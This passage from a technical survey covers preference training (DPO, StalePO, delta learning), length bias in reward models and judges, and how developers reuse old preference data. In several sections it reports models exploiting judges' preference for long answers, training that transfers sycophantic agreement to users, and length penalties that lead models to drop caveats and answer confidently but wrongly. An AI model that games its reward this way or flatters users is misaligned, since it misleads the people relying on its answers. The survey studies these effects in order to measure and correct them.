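where s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and y_b is a response that the new model wrote before training. Each score is the usual β · log(π/π_ref) plus a token-level term. The objective has three parts:

- **Downward pressure on both responses.** At the start both scores are 0, and the loss pushes down only the rejected response. Once that score has fallen to −1, the loss also pushes down the chosen response, about a quarter as hard. The model learns which response is worse without learning to copy the better one. (This calculation leaves out the token-level term.)
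- **An anchor to the model's own response.** The last term of the formula is zero as long as y_b is at least as likely as it was under the reference model. If it becomes less likely, the term pushes its probability back up.
- **A KL term for each token.** At every position in a response, this term compares the whole distribution over possible next tokens with the reference model's. It discourages the policy from concentrating probability on a few tokens, which the total probability of a response would not reveal.

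The ablations show how much the parts depend on each other. All figures are changes in percentage points from the untrained model:

| Method | All checks passed | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the corrections | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| DPO with token-level KL | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| DPO with anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
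| Downward pressure only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| Downward pressure and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |

Downward pressure achieved little without an anchor, even with the token-level term. Adding the anchor made downward pressure useful, and adding the token-level term as well doubled the gain. Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three parts are necessary, but they did not test the anchor and the token-level term together without downward pressure. Each result also comes from a single training run.

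Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed the automated checks. Professional translators then reviewed 2,000 segments and found a similar overall gain of 13.8 points, with fluency up by 37.3. They confirmed that accuracy had fallen, though by less than the automated checks indicated. Most of the new errors were minor passages left untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed.

Results were more modest on about 10,000 unfiltered English-to-Turkish pairs, where StalePO gained 4.6 points and DPO lost 0.2. Humans did not check these results. The new model already had fewer problems with Turkish style, so it had less to learn from the old corrections. A model gains nothing from StalePO if its own outputs are already better than the corrections in every respect, and imitating the corrections makes more sense when they are entirely better. Dhaipule and colleagues did not compare StalePO with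 training on fresh corrections, so the experiment does not show how much of the benefit of new data StalePO recovers.

The old corrections had also become a misleading standard for evaluation, since a developer who judged the models by similarity to them would have picked the wrong one. Imitation raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, by 8.4 points, while StalePO lowered it by 1.0.

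Instead of changing the objective, a developer can adapt old pairs by reweighting them, as Ackermann and colleagues did in simulated experiments. However, reweighting cannot add the information that a chosen response is worse than the model's own.

### Learning from two weaker responses

Ordinary DPO can also improve a model using responses worse than its own. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if it already writes better ones. They tested this on an older dataset, UltraFeedback, after removing all responses from models about as good as Llama 3 or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered the average to 56.1.

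Their larger experiment started from an 8-billion-parameter model called Tülu 3, before its preference training. For each of 271,000 prompts, they took the chosen response from a small model and the rejected one from an even smaller model of the same family. No person or model judged the individual pairs. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks:

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of Tülu 3 after DPO |
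|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, ranked by GPT-4o | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

A simpler experiment shows how a model can go beyond its examples. Llama 3.2 normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per response. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it wrote 81, turning nearly every word into a heading. Training it instead to imitate the three-heading responses reduced the number to 4.4. DPO taught the model to add headings without teaching it how many were enough. Such extrapolation makes weak pairs useful, but it can also lead to overoptimization.

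Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a simple classifier. Let α₀, α_c and α_r measure how closely the student and the two teachers match the ideal classifier, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The teachers supply the chosen and rejected labels. The useful part of the training signal is proportional to

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²)

The useful signal is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if both are worse than the student, but it shrinks as the student improves. For a student with α₀ = 0.5, which classifies 67% of cases correctly, the factor that depends on the student is 0.75. At α₀ = 0.9, or 86% correct, it is 0.19, so the same two teachers provide about a quarter as much useful signal. If the teachers' errors overlap with the student's at the same angle as before, the interference from those errors falls by only about a tenth. The proof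 also requires limiting training time, because the student eventually learns the teachers' errors. Old pairs can therefore still help a better model, but there is less room to train on them repeatedly.

Geng and colleagues trained Tülu 3 on responses from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average quality difference between the paired responses up to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Two pairings made Tülu 3 worse. In these, the largest Qwen model's responses were preferred to those of the 32- and 14-billion-parameter models. Both responses were probably much better than Tülu 3's own, and DPO made both less likely.

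*Decomposing the Delta* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extended the finding to a reasoning model. Pairs from two weak models improved its mathematics about as much as pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 with checked answers. Widening the gap between the weak models' responses added little in mathematics but helped with science and code. The 5,000 pairs with the largest quality differences worked at least as well as all 16,500. A developer with a large old dataset might therefore do better to select the pairs that differ most in quality than to repeat them all.

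### When the chosen response matters more

Pan and colleagues reached a different conclusion with the same version of Tülu 3. They used a reward model to score UltraFeedback responses and built datasets that varied either the quality of the chosen response or the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. Better chosen responses raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was similar, while a wider gap raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

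The two results are compatible because the chosen responses differed in quality relative to the model. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, imitating the best responses raised the win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, imitating weak responses made the model worse, and only the comparison was useful. Even the UltraFeedback pairs that Pan and colleagues built with poorer chosen responses, which were only slightly better than the rejected ones, raised the win rate to 21.3%. A short imitation run on the chosen responses can therefore help a developer tell whether the model benefits from imitating them.

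Pan and colleagues' own formula also allows a model to surpass the chosen responses. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · (π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x))^(1/β)

Suppose 40% of the old chosen responses and 20% of the old rejected ones are good, and the current model writes a good response 60% of the time. If all good responses count as one outcome and all poor ones as another, the optimal model at β = 1 writes a good response 80% of the time. The model improves because good responses are more common among the chosen than among the rejected.

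If the developer keeps the old chosen responses but replaces the rejected ones with the current model's own, good responses are then more common among the rejected, and the optimum falls to 40%. A partial update can therefore make useful old data harmful. Pan and colleagues prove that, for small β, DPO with fixed chosen responses and continually refreshed rejected ones approximates imitation of the chosen responses. In their experiments on UltraFeedback, the two methods reached similar win rates of 37.6% and 35.8%. Imitating the chosen responses is fine if they are still better than the model's own, which the developer should check first.

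### When the difference teaches the wrong lesson

Two models differ in more than quality, and DPO can learn any difference that predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as the use of bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one:

accuracy = ½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|

Here p_c and p_r are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with that feature. If one model always writes the chosen responses and uses bullet points in 70% of them, while the other uses them in 20% of its responses, guessing from bullet points alone picks the chosen response 75% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not make this shortcut less accurate.

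In one set of experiments, a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average after training on pairs that a judge had selected from many models' responses. When only two models wrote responses to the same prompts, the average change was −0.1 points. On mathematics problems, formatting alone was enough to tell one pair of models' responses apart almost perfectly. The prompts had been designed for this Olmo model, so unsuitable prompts cannot explain the lack of improvement, but a mismatch in the responses themselves still could.

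Drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge, improved the average result for three of four other models. The gains were about two points at most, well below those from the judged data. It is unclear why Geng and colleagues had much more success with two models. The two teams used different generators and starting models, and either difference could matter.

Unwanted traits can spread in the same way. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that training on pairs of responses from a strong and a weak model can make another model more likely to agree with users, even though the pairs are not about agreement. The effect depends on which model's responses are labeled as chosen.

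In Amazon's old preference pairs, the rejected text always comes from one translation system and the chosen text always from an editor, so a model can learn to tell them apart by the editors' habits instead of by translation quality. Training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* attributes one such failure to load-balancing settings that were meant for much higher learning rates.

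## Measurements of length growth

Length is probably the easiest accidental difference for a model to exploit. A model can lengthen almost any response, and both people and automated judges choose the longer of two responses somewhat more often. A reward model or a DPO policy learns this preference along with the others in the comparisons. Repeated optimization can then make responses far longer than any in the data.

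### How a slight preference can double the length

Suppose the two responses in every pair differ by 50 tokens, and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time purely because of its length. Chosen responses are then only 10 tokens longer on average. A reward model whose score rises linearly with length fits these choices best when 50 extra tokens add log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, which is 0.0081 points per token. The data don't show where this increase should stop, because annotators never saw a pair with a larger difference in length. The model gives a response that is 300 tokens longer 2.4 more points, which implies a 92% chance of being chosen.

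If the reference model's response lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, the optimal policy has a mean length of

200 + 50² · 0.0081 / β

At β = 0.1 this is about 400 tokens, so a 10-token difference in the data doubles the length. If the developer makes this policy the new reference model and trains on the same pairs again, the mean length rises to about 600. The calculation assumes every round reaches its optimum and no other feature matters. Real training also has limits on response length. But public datasets do contain length preferences of about this size, and the responses of policies trained on them have roughly doubled in length.

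### How much of the reward gain came from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured length growth in RLHF with 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical answers from StackExchange, ranked by upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both responses, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

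The researchers grouped responses by length into 20-token bands and compared the average reward in each band before and after training. The gain within bands is the part of the total reward gain that longer responses do not explain.

| Measurement | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response was chosen | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
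| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Reward gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. The exact share is uncertain because response lengths before and after training barely overlapped on WebGPT and Stack, so few length bands contained responses from both. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share of the gain not due to length was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's responses had less room to grow because they were already close to the length limit at the start.

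Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Automated judges preferred the resulting policies to the supervised model about as often as they preferred policies from ordinary RLHF: 56% against 58% on WebGPT, 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD. The judges' preference for length cannot fully explain this. When the researchers picked the longest of eight responses from the supervised model, the win rate was 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, even though these responses were longer than those of the policies trained on length. Training for length under a KL penalty apparently also made the answers more descriptive, and using reward models learned from human and automatic labels brought no measurable improvement over that.

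The reward models continued to rely on length after extra passes over the data. Throughout several epochs of training, they gave the two responses in most pairs nearly equal scores. Most of their confident predictions favored the longer response, as did most of their confident mistakes.

The researchers also tried removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every length difference. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy averaged 148 tokens and beat the ordinary RLHF policy in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so a dataset with balanced lengths can still produce a reward model that favors long responses.

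### Length growth in DPO, and a penalty against it

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found the same growth with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human comparisons, one of Anthropic's assistant conversations and one of Reddit summaries. Chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in the conversations, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in the summaries. DPO policies wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller β made them longer still.

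Held-out pairs from the same datasets would not have revealed the problem, because the reward implied by a DPO policy depended little on length when measured on recorded responses. Length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in that reward on the policy's own responses.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to subtract α · |y| from the reward, where |y| is the response's length in tokens and α sets the strength of the penalty. The DPO loss then becomes

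loss = −log σ(m + α · (|y⁺| − |y⁻|))

where m is the usual margin. At α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. The policy therefore learns more from the cases in which a short response won. In the 60% example, α = 0.0081 would cancel the preference for length exactly, because the length term alone would already predict the labels.

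The penalty also changed how long the same data seemed useful. Park and colleagues trained policies for two epochs on Anthropic's comparisons at β = 0.1, with GPT-4 as the judge. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled response length and reached its highest win rate within the first tenth of an epoch. After that, only length and KL divergence kept rising. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout both epochs and finished higher, with responses almost half as long.

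Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO quickly exploits the judge's preference for length and then fails to learn subtler features. This is plausible, but the penalized policy may also have avoided several kinds of overoptimization at once, since its KL divergence was less than 40% of the ordinary DPO policy's.

### Length over successive rounds

Growth in length can accumulate when each round starts from the last round's policy. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored its own responses and was then trained with DPO to prefer the best to the worst. Two other projects used similar loops with a control on length. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter model first trained on pairs from an existing dataset. From the second round, it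 trained on its own new responses, scored by a fixed reward model, with a length penalty like Park and colleagues'. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model judged both its own responses and its own judgments.

The table gives the average number of characters in responses to the AlpacaEval prompts:

| Method | Before DPO | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
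|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding, no length control | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 | – | – |
| Iterative DPO, length penalty from round 2 | 1,376 | 2,058 | 1,938 | 2,045 | – |
| Meta-rewarding, length control throughout | 1,943 | 1,949 | 2,001 | 2,064 | 2,003 |

The self-rewarding model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% while its responses more than doubled in length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the gain. In their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, human judges also preferred the later models, but human judges can favor long answers too.

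Runs without the length controls give the clearest evidence that the controls worked. Without the length penalty, responses from iterative DPO reached about 5,600 characters by the third round, almost three times the length with the penalty. Some of the added text was meaningless repetition. When the researchers switched off length control for only the fourth round, the meta-rewarding model's responses averaged 2,212 characters, about 10% more than with the control.

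The meta-rewarding length control changes how preference pairs are chosen and leaves the loss unchanged. It treats responses with scores near the top as equally good and chooses the shortest, then rejects the longest of those with scores near the bottom. With the fourth round's setting, if the best response scores 4.8 and the worst 3.0, any response scoring at least 4.08 counts as near the top, so a concise answer scoring 4.2 can be chosen over a rambling one scoring 4.8.

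### Old pairs or a biased judge

In the first round of iterative DPO, which used existing pairs, responses grew from 1,376 to 2,058 characters. All the other rounds used newly written responses, so reusing old pairs cannot explain the growth in those rounds, but a judge biased toward length can. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) best separates these two explanations. The paper starts from policies already trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose chosen and rejected responses are nearly equal in length. Each policy wrote 16 new responses per prompt, and the reward implied by its earlier DPO training picked the best and worst. The chosen responses in these new pairs were 1,031 characters longer on average than the rejected ones, so the judge strongly favored length even though it came from nearly length-neutral data.

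The researchers subtracted a fixed amount of reward per character, choosing the amount that brought the average difference close to zero. They then trained the Zephyr model for one round on fresh pairs, or on an equal mixture of fresh and old ones:

| Training pairs | Length correction | Average characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh only | None | 2,570 | 15.4% | 13.3% |
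| Fresh only | Fitted | 2,109 | 19.3% | 18.9% |
| Fresh only | Twice the fitted amount | 876 | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Half old, half fresh | None | 2,600 | 19.1% | 15.9% |
| Half old, half fresh | Fitted | 1,848 | 17.7% | 19.0% |
| Half old, half fresh | Twice the fitted amount | 1,185 | 10.8% | 14.9% |

Without a correction to the judge, replacing half the fresh pairs with old ones made little difference to response length. Correcting the judge shortened responses by about 460 characters with fresh pairs alone and 750 with the mixture. The judge was therefore the main cause of length growth in this experiment.

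Chen and colleagues also continued DPO on the old pairs alone for two rounds. Llama 3 improved slightly, from a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% to 21.0%. Zephyr rose from 12.7% to 13.4% and then fell to 5.0%. Its raw win rate also halved, so the length correction did not cause the drop. Zephyr had already trained on this dataset for three epochs and may have had little left to learn from it. Chen and colleagues report no response lengths for these runs.

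Experiments by Park and colleagues show that training on old preference pairs can lengthen responses without any new judge. This can happen even when preferred responses are only slightly longer on average than rejected ones, since a gap of four tokens was enough in Anthropic's conversations. To find the cause of length growth in a particular project, a developer could train one policy on old pairs and another on fresh ones for the same number of updates, then repeat the second run with a length-corrected judge.

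### What a length-controlled win rate measures

Judges that prefer long responses also distort evaluation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a model's win rate would be if its responses were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

P(model wins) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the model's advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the result. The last term accounts for how difficult each prompt is for the baseline. Because tanh levels off at 1, each further increase in length has a smaller effect. Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over all prompts gives the length-controlled win rate.

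Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline (θ = 0), but its responses are one standard deviation longer. If φ is 0.8 and the prompt has no effect, the model wins 65% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The correction removed most of the effect of asking for longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its raw win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with human-voted model rankings from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models this improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

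Correcting win rates for length can change which version of a model looks better. In the iterative DPO experiment, the version trained without a length penalty had a raw win rate of 57.6%, compared with 50.3% for the version trained with one. After correction, the rates were 45.5% without the penalty and 50.5% with it. The correction also reduced the unpenalized version's gain over the starting model from 45 points to 28.

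The corrected figure has its own weaknesses. Responses of 5,600 characters rarely match the length of a baseline that averages about 2,050, so the estimate at equal length depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Dubois and colleagues also inflated the corrected figure by cutting GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters, so that the regression attributed their poor results to shortness. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the corrected rate was 25.9%. Regularizing the length coefficient reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

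The formula also doesn't correct for lists, other formatting, or a judge's preference for its own style. A developer could add such features to the regression, but would first have to suspect that they matter. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how controlling length alone can shift the bias to another feature. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, using length penalties of different strengths and four random seeds for each. The strongest penalty shortened responses from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the model's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and cut its accuracy on open trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so the penalty may have trained the model to drop its caveats.

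A length penalty could also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter, after accounting for differences between models and prompts. A length-controlled win rate would not reveal a shift toward flattery if the judge preferred flattering responses. In the training runs, however, the penalty had no statistically significant effect on flattery.

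### When longer answers are better

Some of the added length may be real improvement, because a longer answer can include a missing step, an exception or a worked example. A reward that ignored this would be wrong. The responses of Chen and colleagues' overcorrected Zephyr shrank to 876 characters and its length-corrected win rate fell by 4.5 points, so the policy had probably lost useful content. Judges preferred the balanced Stack policy, however, even though its responses were little more than half the usual length.

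In Liu and colleagues' run, accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 73.7% to 66.4% in the round that introduced the length penalty. The penalty may have led the model to write out less of its reasoning, but there is no result for the same round without the penalty.

Comparing responses of similar length is a more direct test than a regression. One version calculates separate win rates for prompts where the new model's response is longer and prompts where it is shorter, then averages the two. This works poorly if one group is small, since 20 shorter responses out of 805 would determine half the score. Dubois and colleagues found this method much easier to manipulate than their regression. The truncation trick added 41 points under this method and 8.5 under the regression.

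A developer can also fix the length in the instructions, for example by asking both the old and the new model for about 150 words and discarding answers that miss the target. If the new model still wins, it has learned more than verbosity. If it wins only when both models may write 400 words, the improvement may be in content that needs the extra space. Testing at several lengths distinguishes these cases, and checking factual accuracy at each length can catch the kind of confident errors that Lamparth and colleagues found.

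### How much of the bias remains in 2026

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026) reports that all five of the 2026 language-model judges it tested still favored longer responses, although the tendency to favor a response because of its position had almost disappeared. Replacing an old judge with a current one will therefore not remove the need for a length control.

Recent reward models also tend to give longer responses higher scores. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), the correlation between length and reward on the RewardBench 2 test set ranged from 0.27 to 0.37 for three models, including some whose developers had trained them to avoid length bias. These figures overstate the bias if the better responses in the test also tend to be longer. They are not directly comparable with Singhal and colleagues' correlations of 0.55 to 0.72, which were calculated from several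 responses to the same prompt.

Correcting a reward model after training gives mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, a correction fitted on other data raised the correlation between reward and length from 0.37 to 0.44 in the model where it was already highest. Lamparth and colleagues tested a different correction on five reward models, and it cut the average correlation on AlpacaEval prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, the four strongest models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. The average across prompts was misleading because a policy learns from differences between responses to the same prompt.

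*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses a simple measure that avoids part of this problem:

length bias = accuracy when the longer response is better − accuracy when the shorter response is better

A judge that is right 85% of the time when the better response is longer, and 60% of the time when it is shorter, has a length bias of 25 points. This measure requires trusted labels, but a judge does not score as biased merely because good responses are often long. A developer can use it to test an old reward model on comparisons of the current policy's responses, where Park and colleagues found bias that had not shown up in the original pairs.

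## What developers report from their own training

Companies that improve a model over many rounds must decide each time which data to refresh and which to keep. Their reports cover larger models and far more human judgments than most academic experiments, but they rarely include a run that changes only the age of the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its models and data, has run more such tests.

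### Why Anthropic and Meta kept collecting comparisons

In 2022, Anthropic was retraining its assistant models about once a week, adding new comparisons to its old ones. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes this practice to reward models becoming less reliable at high scores, probably because few of the recorded responses were good enough to earn them. To test reliability, the researchers split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one of the two and scored its responses with both. The scores agreed for about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other.

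Comparisons of the latest policy's responses help fill this gap, but the differences between those responses are harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model correctly ranked 74% of test pairs from the earliest models and only 67% of those from the newest. RLHF also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to several policies at once, taken from different rounds and stages of training.

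Comparisons for one goal can stop improving a model before comparisons for another do. At one stage, Anthropic's policy already scored near the top of the range in the harmlessness data, while its helpfulness scores still had room to rise. Many policies from that period recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Crowdworkers had picked the more harmful response in each harmlessness pair, so the data showed what to avoid but contained few examples of thoughtful answers to harmful requests, and further passes over the same data could not have added any. Anthropic partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

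Meta also collected comparisons weekly for its Llama 2 models in 2023, using responses from the latest versions. *Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly when the policy's responses change. Meta kept all its earlier comparisons, along with about 1.5 million from the public datasets it had started with. The public data did no visible harm, and Meta thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit. Like other developers, Meta trained its reward models for one epoch, and their accuracy was still rising with each new batch of data.

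Meta did drop old data at another stage, but later reversed the decision. The early Llama 2 versions learned by imitating the responses that the reward model scored highest, and version 3 used only responses from version 2. Version 3 improved overall but became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best responses from all earlier versions and reports, without giving figures, that this solved the problem. Each version started again from the base model, so a skill learned in an earlier round could carry over only through the training data.

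For Llama 3 in 2024, Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round but used only the latest batches for DPO, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Both training sets excluded pairs whose responses were similar in quality. The reward model choice agrees with the simulated experiments, in which combining all rounds gave the best results. Old pairs can harm DPO more, because it directly changes the probabilities of the recorded responses. Meta also made the prompts harder as the model improved, so recent batches differed from older ones in prompt difficulty as well as in the age of the responses.

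### New, reused and duplicated prompts in Tülu 3

*OLMo* (2024) reports that Ai2 trained its first OLMo model with three epochs of DPO. By November 2024, Ai2 had switched to one epoch for Tülu 3, after the tests on UltraFeedback described in *Tulu 3* (2024). The tests used a version of DPO that divides each response's log-probability ratio by its number of tokens. For two responses of 500 tokens each, this version's β of 5 has the same effect as a β of 0.01 in ordinary DPO.

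| Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 55.7 |
| 0.0000005 | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| 0.0000005 | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 0.0000001 | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
| 0.0000005 | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 0.0000005 | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |

Three epochs left the model worse than it had been before preference training. Cutting the learning rate to one fifth or tripling β prevented this, but neither matched the result from one epoch. The damage therefore depended on both how far training moved the model and how often it reused each pair.

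Ai2 also tried ordinary DPO for three epochs with the same dataset, β, peak learning rate and batch size as Zephyr's best model. The average score fell from 55.7 to 55.2. Ai2 started from a newer model and measured mathematics, knowledge and coding as well as chat, and either difference could explain why settings that had worked for Zephyr didn't help here.

Ai2 found little benefit in adding preference pairs when the prompts stayed the same. Each UltraFeedback prompt has four rated responses, which can form up to six pairs, and Ai2 used these to build datasets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs. Models trained on the largest dataset performed about as well on average as those trained on the smallest, and slightly worse on a few benchmarks, including AlpacaEval. The added pairs contained no new responses or ratings, so adding them was closer to repeating data than to collecting more. Adding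 pairs with new prompts produced noticeable gains, and the final 8-billion-parameter model was trained on about 271,000 pairs.

Reusing a prompt matters less when the responses and labels are new. Ai2 compared 100,000 prompts that the model had already seen in supervised training with unused prompts from the same sources. The unused prompts gave slightly better results, but the best mixtures contained both kinds. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, reused prompts alone scored 62.3, while a combination of reused and unused prompts scored 61.6. Ai2 also generated new responses and labels for the prompts in three existing preference datasets, and each regenerated dataset worked better than the original.

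A much smaller test on sonnets had results in the same direction. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), DPO raised a text-overlap score by 0.19 points with 97 pairs from reused prompts and by 0.28 points with 65 pairs from unseen ones. With 325 pairs that repeated 65 prompts, the score did not improve. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

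Old responses may also limit stronger models more than weaker ones. Ai2's best mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and by 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Ai2 suspects that most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model.

### How much old preference data did for Olmo 3

For Olmo 3, released in late 2025, Ai2 tuned the number of preference pairs as it did the learning rate. *Olmo 3* reports that scores on AlpacaEval, which measures chat quality, and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell, while scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, were still improving. Each run lasted one epoch, so repetition did not cause the declines. A developer who tracked only mathematics would have continued training after chat quality had begun to decline.

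Ai2 also measured what the preference data from its previous model, OLMo 2, could do for the new one. It trained the same 7-billion-parameter development model on several datasets:

| Preference data | Average score | AlpacaEval 2 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9 | 23.8 | 17.9 |
| Old OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 12.7 |
| New responses from stronger models, ranked by GPT-4.1 | 55.4 | 47.5 | 14.7 |
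| The same, with weak models included and the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 19.1 |
| Responses from a large model over those from a small one | 57.6 | 46.1 | 22.0 |
| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 | 49.8 | 21.1 |

The old data added 3.6 points, about 42% of the 8.5 points that the best new data added. They were therefore still useful overall, although they lowered the coding score by 5 points. When Ai2 first tried replacing them, the new data brought no improvement on average. Most of the new responses came from very capable models, so the chosen and rejected responses were probably too similar. New data became clearly better only when Ai2 made sure that the rejected responses were worse. Comparing old data with a single new dataset may therefore reveal more about how that dataset was built than about the value of fresh data.

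### A reward model that fell behind within a month

Meta has published the most detailed record of a long series of training rounds. Nie and colleagues describe the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which were trained to get people to chat more. In each cycle, annotators compared responses in recent conversations, and Meta added their judgments to all the earlier ones and trained a new reward model. It also rebuilt a set of high-scoring responses from recent user traffic for supervised training. Reinforcement learning produced most of the increase in engagement, while Meta used DPO on a small set of pairs for urgent fixes to safety and style.

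The table shows how often four successive reward models from 2024 ranked pairs correctly. Each had trained on all data up to the month in the first column.

| Training data up to | September pairs | October pairs | November pairs | December pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
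| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly in its own batch but 57.2% in the next, where guessing would give 50%. Label noise alone can't explain the drop, since the October model ranked 72.1% of the same pairs correctly. In a separate set of comparisons, made while annotators chatted with the models, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. The pairs contained responses from different policies, but user requests and product features also changed, so the figures do not isolate the effect of a new policy.

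Accuracy on the September pairs stayed between 71.5% and 74.2% as Meta added later batches. Nie and colleagues credit their consistent annotation guidelines for the lack of conflict between old and new labels. The results show that a reward model needs new comparisons and can learn them without forgetting the old ones, but not that old comparisons help with new responses. Testing that would require a reward model trained on the latest batch alone.

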